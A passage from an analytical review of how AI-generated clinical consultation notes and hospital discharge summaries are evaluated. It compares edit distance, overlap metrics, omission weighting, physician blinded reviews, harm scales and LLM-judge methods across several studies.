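Editing time had a correlation of 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, 0.78 with omissions and 0.83 with the two combined. The correlation is probably stronger for omissions because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a wrong one. Editing time is therefore a reasonable measure of how many errors a draft has, but not of how dangerous they are.

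### Edit distance, BERTScore and the choice of reference

One of the metrics was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It has no knowledge of words, let alone medicine. The researchers calculated each metric with three different references: the consulting doctor's note, the notes the GP took while listening, and the draft as corrected by the GP. These are the correlations with editing time, all signed so that higher is better:

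| Metric | Consulting doctor's note | GP's own notes | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Counting the sentences in the draft, without using a reference, gave a correlation of 0.41. With the consulting doctor's note as the reference, only Levenshtein distance, BERTScore and, barely, METEOR did better. With the GP's own notes as the reference, only Levenshtein distance did better.

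The high figures in the last column are close to circular. The distance between a draft and its corrected version measures the corrections, so it naturally rises with the time spent making them. It can also be calculated only after a clinician has corrected the draft, which makes it unsuitable for testing new models quickly, though it can still be useful for monitoring software in daily use. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes an "edit rate", the Levenshtein distance between the draft and the note the clinician finally filed, divided by the length of the draft. A low edit rate may mean that the draft was good or that the clinician was in a hurry. Moramarco's GPs had just listened to the whole consultation, so they were in a much better position to notice errors.

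The figures in the first column are probably too high as well. They use the consulting doctor's note as the reference, but that note was also one of the five under test, so one note in five was compared with itself and got a perfect score. The doctors' notes also took the least time to correct, which would raise the correlation for every metric.

I would not read too much into Levenshtein distance's lead over BERTScore. Moramarco and colleagues describe it as a plain count of changes, which tends to be larger for longer drafts, and longer drafts take longer to edit. Levenshtein distance also has no consistent lead on error counts. For incorrect statements and omissions combined, its correlation averaged over the three references was 0.65, against 0.71 for BERTScore. Using each note's best score over the three references, the correlations were 0.76 for Levenshtein distance and 0.74 for BERTScore.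 There are no separate error-count figures for the consulting doctor's note alone, which would be the most useful comparison for a benchmark.

Edit distance also shares the main weakness of editing time, which is that it doesn't measure how serious an error is. The GPs' most frequent complaint was repetition, such as a note that mentions "loose and watery stools" and then adds "stool is mainly watery". Removing the second phrase takes 22 character deletions, whereas removing a false "no" from "no blood in stool" takes three, counting the space.

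### Whole notes and single sections

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, tested 21 metrics on a larger scale at Microsoft. Annotators with medical training compared generated notes with references, consulting the conversation where necessary, and counted omissions and hallucinations. In the table, a positive number means that higher metric scores went with fewer errors:

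| Text | Metric | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 whole consultation notes | BERTScore recall | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| | ROUGE-1 precision | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 400 short sections (about 15 words) | BERTScore recall | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| | ROUGE-1 precision | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3,397 history sections | BERTScore recall | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| | ROUGE-1 precision | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Recall was better at detecting omissions and precision at detecting hallucinations, except on the history sections. On the short sections, BERTScore recall tracked omissions well but was useless for detecting hallucinations. Because F1 combines precision and recall into one score, it hides this difference.

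The high correlations for the 54 whole notes probably overstate how well the metrics would work elsewhere. The references for these notes began as drafts from summarisation models, which makes shared wording more likely. The annotators also counted omissions against the same reference that the metrics used, whereas Moramarco's GPs worked from the recording. When the researchers split notes from the same collection into sections, most correlations fell to around 0.2. The shorter text may not be the only reason for the drop, because annotators marked phrases rather than whole facts in that part of the study.

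### What ten physicians preferred

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics with readers' preferences instead of error counts. Five radiologists read summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital physicians read summaries of patients' questions and of progress notes. For each of 100 cases per task, they read one summary by GPT-4 and one by a medical expert, without knowing which was which. They used a five-point scale to rate which summary was more complete, which was more correct and which was more concise. The researchers had also run GPT-4 on doctor-patient conversations, but left these out of the reader study because the transcripts were too long to read in such numbers.

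Physicians preferred GPT-4's summaries in 36% of cases and the experts' in 19%, and rated the rest equal. Their judgements correlated with the metrics at only about 0.2. BLEU was most closely related to completeness. BERTScore and MEDCON, which counts shared medical concepts, were most closely related to correctness.

For these correlations, the researchers used the strength of each preference and ignored its direction, so a strong preference for GPT-4's summary counted the same as an equally strong preference for the expert's. They reasoned that two identical summaries would get a perfect metric score and no preference either way. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that readers had slightly stronger preferences, for either summary, when GPT-4's wording was further from the expert's. It does not show that a summary with a higher BERTScore is better.

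### Why a weak correlation cannot rank two good systems

Suppose a metric did have a correlation of 0.2 with quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen summaries is really the better one is:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = 0.2 this is 56%, only a little better than tossing a coin. For r = 0.5 it is 67%.

Averaging over a large test set reduces only random errors. If one system's phrasing is closer to the references, it will score slightly higher on nearly every case, and testing on a thousand cases will only measure that misleading advantage more precisely. This matters most when both systems are good, because they may then differ more in style than in quality.

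Correlations also shrink when the summaries are all of similar quality. Let u be the spread of quality among the summaries of interest, divided by the spread among those in the original test. If the metric's random error stays the same, the new correlation is:

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In Moramarco's study, Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.55 with editing time. The notes came from ten models and the consulting doctors, and they ranged from good to contradictory. If the drafts varied only a third as much, the range-restriction formula would put the correlation at about 0.21. A metric that did well on the BART models of 2022 could therefore be nearly useless for choosing between two current models.

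### MED-OMIT: weighting omissions by their bearing on the diagnosis

A good note leaves out most of what the patient said, so a simple count of omitted facts penalises sensible editing. Ben Abacha and colleagues gave medical words double weight in BERTScore, but a medical word can still be irrelevant to the patient's problem, and the weighting barely changed the metric's average correlation with omissions (from 0.31 to 0.33 for precision).

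Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weight each omitted fact by how much it matters for the diagnosis. They worked at Curai Health, and their metric uses GPT-4 at every step:

1. It lists the facts in the conversation and identifies those that the summary leaves out, wholly or partly.
2. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses, based on the conversation.
3. It rates each fact as critical (weight 1), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
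4. It groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of n gets a weight of 1/n, so a fact that is the only sign of something gets 1.
5. It takes the highest of a fact's weights and adds up the results for all omitted facts.

In one of the paper's examples, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure has been tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary omitted five facts. Her low haemoglobin, the reason the doctor had called her in, has a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function has 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness have 0.1 each, so the total is 1.8. The weights depend on the case, because the trip could have been critical if the doctor had suspected Lyme disease. A weight of 0.1 seems too low for the absence of breathlessness in a patient with heart failure and swollen legs. Models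 tend to omit this kind of negative finding.

Three doctors checked 330 facts. In 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4 on whether the fact was missing, and in 89.3% they agreed on its importance. The importance figure is probably inflated, because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating already filled in and only had to change it if they disagreed.

The weights can change which of two summaries looks worse. One summary in the study had a single omission, swollen ankles, which GPT-4 rated as critical. Another had five omissions, none with the maximum weight. For comparing *models*, however, the weights added almost nothing:

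| Model | Omissions per summary | Total weight | Weight per omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.72 | 2.41 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.61 | 3.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5.97 | 3.85 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.15 | 4.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 9.82 | 6.45 | 0.66 |

All eight models in the study rank in the same order whether omitted facts are counted equally or weighted by importance. The better models omitted fewer facts, but those facts were about as important on average as the ones the weaker models omitted.

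Adding up the weights also makes ten trivial omissions count as much as one critical one. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of Thai consultation notes, avoids this with a separate score for only those facts that affect diagnosis or treatment or that the note must contain. Including treatment is sensible because leaving out a penicillin allergy could be disastrous even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

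MED-OMIT also provides some direct evidence that overlap metrics do worse on summaries from better models. For GPT-3.5's summaries, the number of omissions had a correlation of −0.24 with ROUGE and −0.34 with BERTScore. For GPT-4's, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.06, and neither was statistically significant. GPT-4 was judging its own summaries and may have overlooked some of its own omissions, so the two sets of correlations aren't fully comparable.

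### Error rates per sentence

Another option is to drop the reference and have clinicians check every sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 this way with 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of generated notes. The reported hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%.

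The omission and hallucination percentages seem to have different denominators. According to TORTUS, the company behind the study, the team also analysed 49,590 sentences of transcript, and the omission rate is naturally a share of those. That would make about 1,700 omissions and 190 hallucinations, or roughly nine omissions for every hallucination. Some of the hallucinations are inaccuracies by the definitions used here. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and errors of negation another 30%.

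Hallucinations also look rarer when counted per sentence than per note. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing at least one hallucination, if errors occur independently.

All the authors were affiliated with Tortus, which sells note-writing software to GPs. They conclude that their best set-ups made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by humans, but this comparison depends heavily on how each study defines an error. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, hallucination rates in such studies range from 1.47%, the Tortus figure, to 61.6%.

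### Faulty references and newer models

Gupta and colleagues at Suki AI, whose planted errors barely changed ROUGE and BERTScore, also checked the unaltered reference notes. People had made these notes by correcting a model's drafts, and they came from ACI-Bench, a public collection of role-played consultations that MED-OMIT also uses. Clinicians found hallucinations in 44 of the 1,878 sentences in 40 notes. Reviewing every disagreement between the clinicians and an LLM judge raised the count to 102 (5.4%), spread over 32 notes. One note describes a tender left wrist in a patient who had come about her right arm. All 40 notes left out something they should have included.

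The reviewer who settled the disagreements could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised the count. But even the first count, 2.3% of sentences, is higher than the rate Asgari and colleagues report for GPT-4. A model that identifies the wrist correctly scores lower for it on every reference-based metric.

Clinicians' ratings were not a good guide to errors either. Suki AI's users rated 1,446 real notes from 1 to 5, and the correlation between these ratings and a combined error score from LLM judges was only −0.15. By the judges' count, notes with the top rating still omitted about 21% of the relevant facts. The study does not show whether the judges were too strict or satisfied users had missed a lot.

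In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, on writing notes for 326 conversations. Each model's score was the average of seven of the usual reference-based metrics. With one example note in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning off, the models scored 0.527, 0.521 and 0.517 respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.484. Two LLM judges also ranked GPT-5.4 highest with reasoning off and scored it much lower with reasoning on.

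That agreement is weaker support for the metrics than it seems, because the judges also saw the reference note and may have rewarded resemblance to it, as Faisal acknowledges. Gemma-4-E4B was also both one of the models tested and one of the judges. Ten of the conversations came from the same set of mock consultations that Moramarco's GPs had worked on, but no clinician corrected the drafts in this study.

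## Blinded comparisons of physicians' and models' hospital courses

In a blinded comparison, reviewers read the physician's hospital course and the model's without knowing which is which, and ideally check both against the patient's record. Unlike a reference-based metric, this method does not define the physician's text as the right answer, so reviewers can mark it down too, and the model loses nothing by wording a fact differently. Aali and colleagues' clinicians compared texts this way for 30 short cases and preferred GPT-4's. Two larger American studies gave reviewers the record of the whole stay.

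### Errors in both texts at UCSF

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, used the notes from each stay to write the narrative part of the discharge summary, including the hospital course. The reviewers were 22 senior physicians. Fourteen were hospitalists, who treat general inpatients and write discharge summaries. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where doctors receive these summaries.

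Two hospitalists independently listed the errors in each pair of texts, using the notes as the standard for both, and a third physician merged their lists. These two hospitalists and two of the receiving doctors also rated each text from 1 to 5:

| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence | 4.16 | 4.01 |
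| Inaccuracies per text | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per text | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Fabrications per text | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per text | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The reviewers had no clear preference between the physicians' and the model's texts, and the small differences in overall quality and fabrications were not statistically significant. But the model made 60% more errors, mainly because it omitted twice as much. The overall quality scores did not show this difference, perhaps because the model's texts were shorter and easier to follow.

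The physicians probably didn't invent everything that was counted as a fabrication in their summaries. As the researchers point out, a doctor may know something that isn't in the notes, and here loses marks for including it in the summary.

The researchers also calculated BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and a similarity score based on vectors for the whole text. All four correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings. As a check, the researchers compared each model text with a physician's text about a different, randomly chosen patient. The vector score was still high, so much of it seems to reflect what any two discharge narratives have in common.

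These were fairly simple stays. The researchers excluded patients who died or moved between specialties, along with stays with very long notes. Only 6,189 of 145,501 stays met all the criteria.

### The harm scale

The UCSF hospitalists also scored how much harm each error, and each text as a whole, could do. They used a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adapted to cover potential rather than actual harm:

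- 0: no potential for harm
- 1: emotional distress or inconvenience
- 2: need for additional treatment
- 3: temporary harm
- 4: permanent harm
- 5: lifelong injury or disfigurement
- 6: severe permanent harm
- 7: death

The average error scored 1.35 for harm in the model's texts and 1.34 in the physicians'. Whole texts scored 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the physicians, a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the model made more errors of about the same severity. Multiplying errors per text by average harm per error gives 3.9 for the model and 2.4 for the physicians.

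Averages on this scale can be misleading, though, because one potentially fatal error and six harmless ones average 1, the same as seven minor inconveniences. The number of serious errors is more useful. Six errors in the model's texts and five in the physicians' scored 4 or more. Of these eleven, ten were omissions, one was an inaccuracy and none was a fabrication.

The scores are also predictions, since nobody followed the patients to see whether an error led to harm. The next doctor might have noticed a missing drug or asked the patient about it. Steps 4 and 5 also overlap, because the full definition of step 4 already includes lifelong injury.

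### Editing towards a standard at NYU

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) at New York University (NYU) measured how much work each text needed. They first needed a definition of a good hospital course. William Small says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that the team searched the literature and found no agreed one. Eight physicians therefore wrote a standard called the "4Cs", which requires a hospital course to be complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning free of fabrications and other false statements.

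The team took 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days. A tool in the hospital's record system, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drafted a hospital course for each. The test then had three stages:

1. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the patient's record for ten minutes, without the discharge narrative.
2. The resident had three minutes to improve each text towards the 4Cs, without knowing who or what had written it.
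3. Two senior hospitalists, also blinded, read the record for ten minutes and compared the edited texts on each of the 4Cs.

The main measure was the percentage edited, which is the Levenshtein distance between the original and edited versions divided by the length of the longer version. The researchers also turned both versions into vectors and measured the distance between them to estimate the change in meaning.

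| Average | Model's text | Physician's text |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Levenshtein distance | 617 | 782 |
| Percentage edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Small and colleagues conclude that the model's drafts were closer to the standard, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The difference in Levenshtein distance was not statistically significant, and the same number of changes is a smaller percentage of a longer text. The physicians' texts also varied much more in length, and adding a paragraph to a very short text produces a high percentage change.

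The model also had an advantage because the team had spent six weeks refining its instructions to fit the 4Cs, whereas the physicians had written their texts for ordinary care, apparently without that standard. Because editing stopped after three minutes, the edit distance reflects only what residents fixed in that time, which may be less than what was wrong.

### The near-equal composite score

The hospitalists' verdicts became numbers from −10 (physician's text significantly better) to 10 (model's text significantly better), with 5 points for "slightly better". These are the averages over 200 evaluations:

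| | Average | Better text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00 | Model's |
| Concise | −1.02 | No significant difference |
| Cohesive | 0.70 | No significant difference |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 | Physician's |
| Composite (sum) | 1.70 | No significant difference |

The composite can reach 40 points in either direction, and a single verdict of "slightly better" on one of the 4Cs is worth 5, so 1.70 is very close to a tie. But this near-tie comes from adding up differences in opposite directions, so greater completeness can offset false statements. It also hides large differences between individual pairs (standard deviation 14.24).

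In 129 of the 200 evaluations, the hospitalists saw no difference in confabulations between the two texts. They judged the physician's text better in 52, though only slightly better in 43 of those, and the model's better in 19. These ratings don't show how many confabulations each text contained, and nobody scored the potential for harm. The hospitalists attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. GPT-4 could not process a whole record at the time, so the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often confused the order of events. Newer models accept much longer input.

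The hospitalists saw only the edited texts, so the extra errors have two possible explanations. The residents may have trusted the model's fluent text too readily, or its drafts may have contained more errors than anyone could correct in three minutes. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can persuade clinicians that its output is correct. Testing that explanation would require counting the errors before and after editing.

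### The physician's text as a standard

Newer models will have different error rates, but the findings about physicians still matter for any benchmark that uses physicians' texts as references. At UCSF, physicians' texts averaged nearly two errors each, and the NYU residents changed an average of 45% of each physician's text in three minutes. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and its raters reported errors 11 times in the AI's summaries and 12 times in the clinicians'.

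The physicians' texts at UCSF were still more comprehensive than the model's and had half as many omissions. But a reference with errors is a poor basis for ranking two good models whose scores differ by only a point or two.

Reviewers also found the model's texts less complete than the physicians' at UCSF and in Groningen, but more complete at NYU. Length may explain part of this difference, since NYU's model wrote more than the physicians did and Groningen's wrote less. The NYU tool lets the user choose a preferred length, so a draft's completeness may depend on that setting as well as on the model.

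### Error rates without a physician's text for comparison

In the earlier emergency department study, also at UCSF, Williams and colleagues checked the models' summaries against the source but did not include summaries by physicians:

| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Free of all errors | 33% | 10% |
| With an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| With a fabrication | 42% | 64% |
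| With an omission | 47% | 50% |

GPT-4 made errors in two-thirds of its summaries, but the study cannot show whether doctors would have made fewer. Some of the fabrications resulted from blanks in the de-identified notes, and others were follow-up advice that was often suitable but absent from the note. Excluding these two kinds of error raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

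The omissions are harder to excuse because each summary was based on a single note, and the median note was about 800 words long. A fifth of GPT-4's summaries left out something from the physical examination, and one did not mention a report of a suspicious injury. GPT-4's summaries had far fewer inaccuracies and fabrications than the older model's, but almost as many omissions. The average harm score was low, at 0.57, though only one physician assigned the scores.

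### A neurology study from 2023

Hartman, Bapat and colleagues (2023), in *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients*, compared their model's hospital courses with physicians'. They trained BART on records from a New York hospital, where the average stay had 81,500 words of documentation and the average hospital course had 591. The results are now dated, but they include an overlap score and clinicians' ratings.

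The system's ROUGE-2 recall was 13.76 out of 100, which the researchers considered good for such long sources. Two physicians, both co-authors of the paper, rated 25 pairs of model and physician texts from 1 to 10 and agreed that a 7 for quality met the standard of care. The model's texts received at least a 7 in 62% of ratings, and the physicians' texts did in 94%. No one could have predicted the 62% from the ROUGE score, because there is no known ROUGE-2 value at which a hospital course becomes acceptable.

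To reduce fabrications, Hartman and colleagues stopped the model from using medical terms that were not in the source. A team that chose by ROUGE would have dropped this restriction, because it lowered ROUGE-2 from 14.44 to 13.76. Yet in the day-by-day summaries from which the system assembled the hospital course, an automatic check found unsupported content in 26.7% of sentences with the restriction and 28.8% without it.

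Metrics also conflicted with clinicians' ratings in the same hospital's emergency department. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), the model's notes had a higher ROUGE-2 score than the physicians' (0.322 against 0.088). But clinicians rated the physicians' notes higher on all six qualities they considered, including correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

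### Trust ratings in Groningen

The Groningen study (Mehri and colleagues, *eBioMedicine*, April 2026) is larger than either American comparison. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote hospital courses for patients from 16 departments. Two clinicians read each of the 292 pairs and answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

| | Model's summaries | Physicians' summaries |
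|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One reviewer trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither reviewer trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

Out of 584 individual answers for each, the model's summaries received 52 refusals and the physicians' received 13. Yet the median total for completeness, correctness and conciseness was 14 out of 15 for both, because the model lost points for completeness and gained them for conciseness. A doctor can safely use a wordy summary but not one that omits the treatment plan, which may explain why answers to the trust question differed even though the totals were equal.

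The reviewers did not have the full record, so their answers show how convincing each summary was, not whether it was accurate. The blinding may also have been imperfect. Mehri and colleagues write that clinicians in an earlier study by the group, *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* (2025), could usually tell which text was the model's. Some refusals may therefore reflect distrust of software, although clinicians in that study trusted both kinds of text about equally. In the neurology study, by contrast, the raters mistook 34% of the physicians' texts for the model's.

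The sample may not be typical either, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week had a finished letter from a physician. Doctors there have also tried the tool in ordinary work, generating 379 drafts in nine weeks (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026, *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*).

### Omissions that reviewers do not find

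A reviewer can't find an omission without knowing what else the record contains, and ten minutes is not long to read the record of a week's stay.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) counted about 580 sentences of notes per admission at one academic hospital. They trained software on past hospital courses to predict which of these sentences a clinician would include. For each of 25 hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the software listed the ten most likely omissions. Two clinicians judged the 250 suggestions separately, and 141, or 5.6 per summary, were accepted as meaningful omissions by at least one of them.

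The UCSF hospitalists, who had to find omissions themselves, listed 1.75 per model text, including those noticed by only one of two reviewers. The gap suggests that unaided reviewers overlook many omissions, as Bedi and colleagues' clinicians did when they found only half of those GPT-5 had identified. It is not proof, because the hospitals and models were different. Lin and colleagues also gave their clinicians a short explanation with each suggestion and included no harmless ones as a control, so the clinicians may have accepted too many.

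### Reviewers who do not know the patient

None of these reviewers knew the patients, so a physician could lose marks for a true statement based on something learned at the bedside.

The problem is clearest in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026). Emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o with those that UCSF doctors had written for 99 patients. The reviewers saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, plus up to seven notes from an earlier hospital stay. GPT-4o had the same notes, but the original doctor had also met the patient. Reviewers gave GPT-4o 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the doctors 3.40. The doctors may have scored lower partly because their summaries included true statements that the reviewers could not confirm.

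Golchini and colleagues removed 12 comparisons in which the doctor's sentence described a different complaint from the one given to the model, but this would not exclude comparisons with smaller differences. Reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's sentence 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%), so the preference could be due to chance.

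### Disagreement between reviewers

Only one physician judged each of Golchini's pairs, so disagreement between physicians can't be measured. Where two people judged the same text, they often differed. At least one of Lin's two clinicians accepted 141 suggested omissions, and both accepted 71 of these. At UCSF, eight reviewers needed retraining in how to classify errors before the study began.

At NYU, the two hospitalists gave the same verdict on only 26% to 47% of pairs, depending on which of the 4Cs they were judging, and were within one step of each other on 63% to 88%. During development, three physicians had agreed well when they answered yes or no to whether a hospital course was complete, concise or cohesive. The researchers did not test agreement on confabulations at that stage because they expected few.

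Small and colleagues analysed the 200 evaluations as if they were independent, although they covered only 100 pairs. Two opinions on the same pair carry less information than opinions on two different pairs, so the study's p-values are probably somewhat too small. The large difference in completeness would very likely remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the smaller difference in confabulations (p = 0.002) is less certain to.

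## Language models as graders of clinical summaries

Physician reviews, like those at UCSF and NYU, take too long to repeat every time a hospital changes its model or prompt. LLM judges are much faster, and unlike overlap metrics, they can read the patient's notes. Some score a whole summary from 1 to 5, while others check it one fact at a time. In several studies, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This agreement makes judges useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous error.

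### The PDSQI-9 rating instrument

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scale for rating summaries that a language model writes from several notes. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, adapted it from an older scale for clinicians' notes. They added items on citations and stigmatizing language and rewrote others to cover fabrications and omissions.

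| Item | What the physician judges | Agreement between physicians (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Citations are present and appropriate | 0.77 |
| Succinct | The summary is brief and does not repeat itself | 0.66 |
| Thorough | It covers all the patient's pertinent issues | 0.42 |
| Organized | Its structure helps the reader follow the clinical course | 0.40 |
| Accurate | It contains no incorrect information | 0.39 |
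| Useful | It is relevant and informative | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | It reflects an understanding of the patient and helps in planning care | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | It is clear and unambiguous | 0.15 |
| Stigmatizing | It is free of stigmatizing language (yes or no) | not calculated |

To validate the scale, the researchers used notes from three to five earlier visits or stays for each of 200 patients. GPT-4o or one of two smaller models summarised the notes for a doctor about to see the patient in clinic. The researchers told the models to put mistakes in many of the summaries so that their quality would vary widely. Seven physicians then completed 779 evaluations, each taking about ten minutes. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from the smaller models when instructed to write badly.

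The paper's main figure for agreement is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867. An ICC estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries rather than from disagreement between raters. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.575. The two figures are compatible because this ICC describes the average score of a panel, while alpha describes individual physicians. A reliability of 0.575 for one physician becomes 0.87 for the average of five, by the formula applied earlier to therapists' scores. A hospital that uses one physician per summary should expect the lower figure.

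Accurate and Thorough, the items closest to faithfulness and completeness, had alphas of only about 0.4. Most summaries scored 4 or 5 for accuracy despite the planted mistakes, and such clustering tends to lower alpha. Scores for Thorough covered the scale more evenly, so clustering does not explain its low alpha. Physicians disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were longer. The median patient had about 5,100 tokens of notes, less than half the average for a Columbia admission, so physicians could agree even less about the completeness of a hospital course.

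### An LLM judge for PDSQI-9

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had language models apply the same scale. Each model received the patient's notes, the summary, the intended reader's specialty, the scoring rules and sometimes a few example evaluations, and returned a score for each item. The researchers ran each model seven times per summary and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians.

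The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, with five examples in its prompt. On 40 summaries set aside for testing, its ICC with the physicians was 0.818 and its alpha 0.68. An evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. When o3-mini replaced one of the physicians, the panel's ICC did not change significantly.

These figures somewhat overstate how closely the judge agreed with the physicians. Croxford and colleagues used a type of ICC that measures consistency, so a judge that scored every summary one point too high would still get a perfect result. o3-mini usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. The narrow confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) suggests that the calculation pooled all the items. If so, some of the measured agreement comes just from the judge giving high scores on items where nearly every summary does well, such as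 Comprehensible.

The wide range of quality among the summaries raised the agreement too. An ICC of 0.818 for the two medians corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between them. If the summaries varied only a third as much in quality, that correlation would fall to about 0.30, according to the range-restriction formula from the section on consultation notes.

Other judges did worse, sometimes because they gave high scores for superficial signs of quality. GPT-4o gave one summary 5 for Synthesized because it grouped the information by theme. The physicians' median was 2, and o3-mini also gave it 2 because the summary listed facts without identifying the most urgent problem. Having several copies of o3-mini discuss the scores lowered the ICC to 0.768. In one case the copies agreed on 5 for Organized, while o3-mini on its own gave 3, the same as the physicians, because an event was out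 of order.

### Checking one fact at a time

A score of 3 for Thorough doesn't tell a developer what is missing. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, replace it with a short list of facts:

1. A senior physician reads the patient's original discharge summary and picks three key facts that any good summary must contain. A language model can suggest candidates.
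2. Ten language models each decide whether the generated summary includes the fact, and the majority decides.
3. The same "jury" votes on whether the summary contradicts the fact.

One key fact was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. In another case, the jury flagged a summary that said a patient had started apixaban, when the doctors had switched the patient to it from another anticoagulant. The difference matters because the next doctor may need to know why they stopped the first drug.

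VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues tested on MIMIC-III hospital courses, starts from the generated summary instead:

1. Software splits the summary into sentences, or into single claims such as "the patient has a history of COPD".
2. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
3. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes, with their dates.
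4. Llama 3.1 70B labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and explains why.

In one hospital course, the model wrote that doctors intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. The retrieved notes gave a procedure as the reason, so VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported". Agreement with clinicians improved as the system retrieved more facts, and was still improving at 50. The older metrics in the Columbia study did best on average with about one source sentence, so a large language model can apparently make better use of the extra context.

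The two methods divide by different totals:

- key-fact score = key facts in the summary ÷ key facts on the list
- support rate = supported statements ÷ statements in the summary

The first measures completeness and the second faithfulness. Take the patient from the opening section who goes home after pneumonia with a blood culture still pending, and suppose the physician lists the diagnosis, the antibiotic and the culture as key facts. Two invented drafts have 20 statements each:

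| | Key-fact score | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true, but the culture is missing | 2/3 | 20/20 |
| All three key facts are there, with four fabrications | 3/3 | 16/20 |

A hospital would need to check the draft against both the record and the list of key facts. Checking the draft's statements against the record cannot reveal the missing culture, because the draft doesn't mention it. Checking against the list reveals fabrications only if they contradict a key fact.

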